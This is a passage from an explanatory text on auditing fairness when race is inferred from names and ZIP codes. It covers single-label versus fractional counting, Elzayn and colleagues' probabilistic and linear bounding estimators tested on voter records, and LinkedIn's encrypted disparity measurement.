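$$\Pr[\text{race} \mid \text{surname}, \text{place}] \propto \Pr[\text{race} \mid \text{surname}] \times \Pr[\text{place} \mid \text{race}].$$

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are in group A and half in group B. An applicant with that name lives in a ZIP code where 0.1% of group A and 0.3% of group B live. The probability that the applicant is in group B is then 0.3/(0.1 + 0.3), or 75%. A variant of the method also uses first names.

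The calculation assumes that among people of the same race, surnames are unrelated to where people live. That is doubtful, since relatives who share a surname often live near each other.

### Giving everyone a single label

One can then assign each person to their most likely group and compute the gap as usual. Suppose this mislabels 20 of the lender's 100 applicants in each group.

| Whom the labels get wrong | Accepted per 100 labeled A | Accepted per 100 labeled B | Measured gap |
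|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 56 | 32 | 0.24 |
| 20 from each group, at random | 51.2 | 36.8 | 0.14 |
| 20 from each group, by neighborhood | 59 | 29 | 0.30 |

With random mistakes, each labeled group is a mixture of the two true groups, so the measured gap shrinks. The acceptance rate for those labeled A, for example, is 0.8 × 0.56 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.512. But address-based mistakes are not random. In the last row, the 20 mislabeled members of group A live in poorer, mostly group B neighborhoods, and the lender accepts only 7 of them. The 20 mislabeled members of group B live in richer areas, and the lender accepts 10 of them, so the measured gap is too large.

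Xin and colleagues found both effects among 1.85 million North Carolina voters, whose self-reported race is public. They assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code. By reported race, black voters' monthly premiums were $2.66 higher than white voters'. Mixing alone would have reduced the gap to $1.71, but the gap by inferred race was $3.42. Adjusting for age, gender and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment did not remove the overestimate. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the inferred labels made the unadjusted gap slightly too small, so an auditor can't apply one standard correction.

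The labels were correct for 81% of all voters but only 65% of black voters, and most of the other black voters were labeled white. These data may exaggerate the problem because the premiums and the inferred labels both depend directly on ZIP code.

### Counting one person in both groups

An applicant with a 75% chance of being in group B can count as three-quarters of a person in group B and a quarter in group A. The additive form allows this because each acceptance can add a fraction of its usual amount to each group's rate.

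Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features*, use two estimators. Let $g_i$ be the probability that person $i$ is in group A, and let $f_i$ be the decision. The probabilistic estimator compares fractional counts:

$$D^P = \frac{\sum_i g_i f_i}{\sum_i g_i} - \frac{\sum_i (1-g_i) f_i}{\sum_i (1-g_i)}.$$

The linear estimator is the slope of a straight line fitted to the decisions, with $g_i$ on the horizontal axis:

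$$D^L = \frac{\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)(g_i - \bar g)}{\sum_i (g_i - \bar g)^2},$$

where $\bar f$ and $\bar g$ are averages. For the TPR gap, the sums include only truly positive people.

The probabilistic estimate is never further from zero than the linear one. Suppose the 100 applicants labeled A in the table each have $g_i = 0.8$ and the others each have $g_i = 0.2$. If the labeling mistakes are random, $D^L$ is 0.144/0.6 = 0.24, which equals the true disparity, and $D^P$ is only 0.09. If the mistakes depend on neighborhood, $D^L$ is 0.50 and $D^P$ is 0.18, so the true value of 0.24 lies between them.

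Elzayn and colleagues proved when the true disparity $D$ lies between the two. In large samples,

$$D^P = D - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(f, A \mid g)]}{\mathrm{Var}(A)}, \qquad D^L = D + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(f, g \mid A)]}{\mathrm{Var}(g)},$$

where $A$ is 1 for members of group A and 0 for everyone else. The covariance in the formula for $D^P$ is positive if, among people with the same $g$, the lender accepts members of group A more often. The covariance in the formula for $D^L$ is positive if, within each group, it accepts people with a higher $g$ more often. If both are positive, $D^P \le D \le D^L$, and if both are negative, the order reverses. If a lender favored group B within each neighborhood but favored group A's neighborhoods overall, the signs would differ and both estimates would be too high.

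An auditor can use a small sample of people whose group is known to check the signs and to correct group probabilities that are systematically too high or too low. PPV is harder to handle because the probabilities would have to be right among the people each classifier accepts.

### The test on voter records

Elzayn and colleagues tested the estimators in six southern states that record voters' race. In each state, they trained a model to predict who voted in 2016, then measured its disparities between black and other voters on 150,000 people, using the known race of only 1,500. For the rest, they inferred each person's probability of being black from names and addresses. Assigning each person a single label instead would have identified only 30% to 52% of black voters, depending on the state. In Florida, such labels were correct for 89% of people, but labeling nobody black would have been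 correct for about 86%.

After allowing for sampling error, the bounds contained the true gap in selection rate, TPR and FPR in every state. They were on average 3.8 times narrower than the bounds from an earlier method by Nathan Kallus, Xiaojie Mao and Angela Zhou, which often could not show which group had the higher rate. The earlier method was at a disadvantage because it makes less use of data on people whose race is known.

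The measurement test did not include a harder comparison, with estimates from the 1,500 people with known groups alone. If 300 of them are black, the standard error formula implies that this sample can estimate the selection gap to within about 0.06 without any inference from names. Inferred groups should help more when the known sample is smaller, but then the signs of the covariances are harder to check.

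Elzayn and colleagues compared training on all the Florida training data with training only on the voters of known race. In the first method, they limited the linear estimate of disparity on all the data and used the voters of known race to enforce the covariance conditions. The average disparity on new voters met the target in all 12 settings with this method and in none with the second. The covariance conditions held in about 81% of the first method's runs, but the estimates bounded the true disparity in about 97%.

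### Fractional counting at LinkedIn

The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) concludes that inferred groups remain useful for assessing fairness despite the error they add. LinkedIn uses them to check its ranking systems. In the process Osoba and colleagues describe, one team holds the race probabilities and another holds the model's results. The second team encrypts its results in a way that still permits addition and multiplication by known numbers, which is all that fractional counting requires. The first team computes the weighted sums without reading the results, and the second decrypts only the totals and divides them. Nobody assigns a member to a single race, and the system deletes the individual estimates afterwards.

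Osoba and colleagues call one of the metrics a false positive rate, but it divides false positives by the size of the whole group instead of the number of truly negative members. The lender's two groups would score 0.08 and 0.14 on this metric, although their actual FPRs are equal.

To measure sampling error, the system recomputes each group's result on about 1,000 random resamples and reports a disparity when the groups' intervals do not overlap. This is stricter than requiring an interval for the gap to exclude zero, so it will miss some real disparities. Resampling also can't detect errors in the race probabilities, because every resample reuses them. The system uses fractional counts without the linear estimate. In the lender example with random mistakes, those counts shrank a gap of 0.24 to 0.09. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the probabilities can affect the measured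 disparities, and they leave calibrating BISG for LinkedIn's members to future work.
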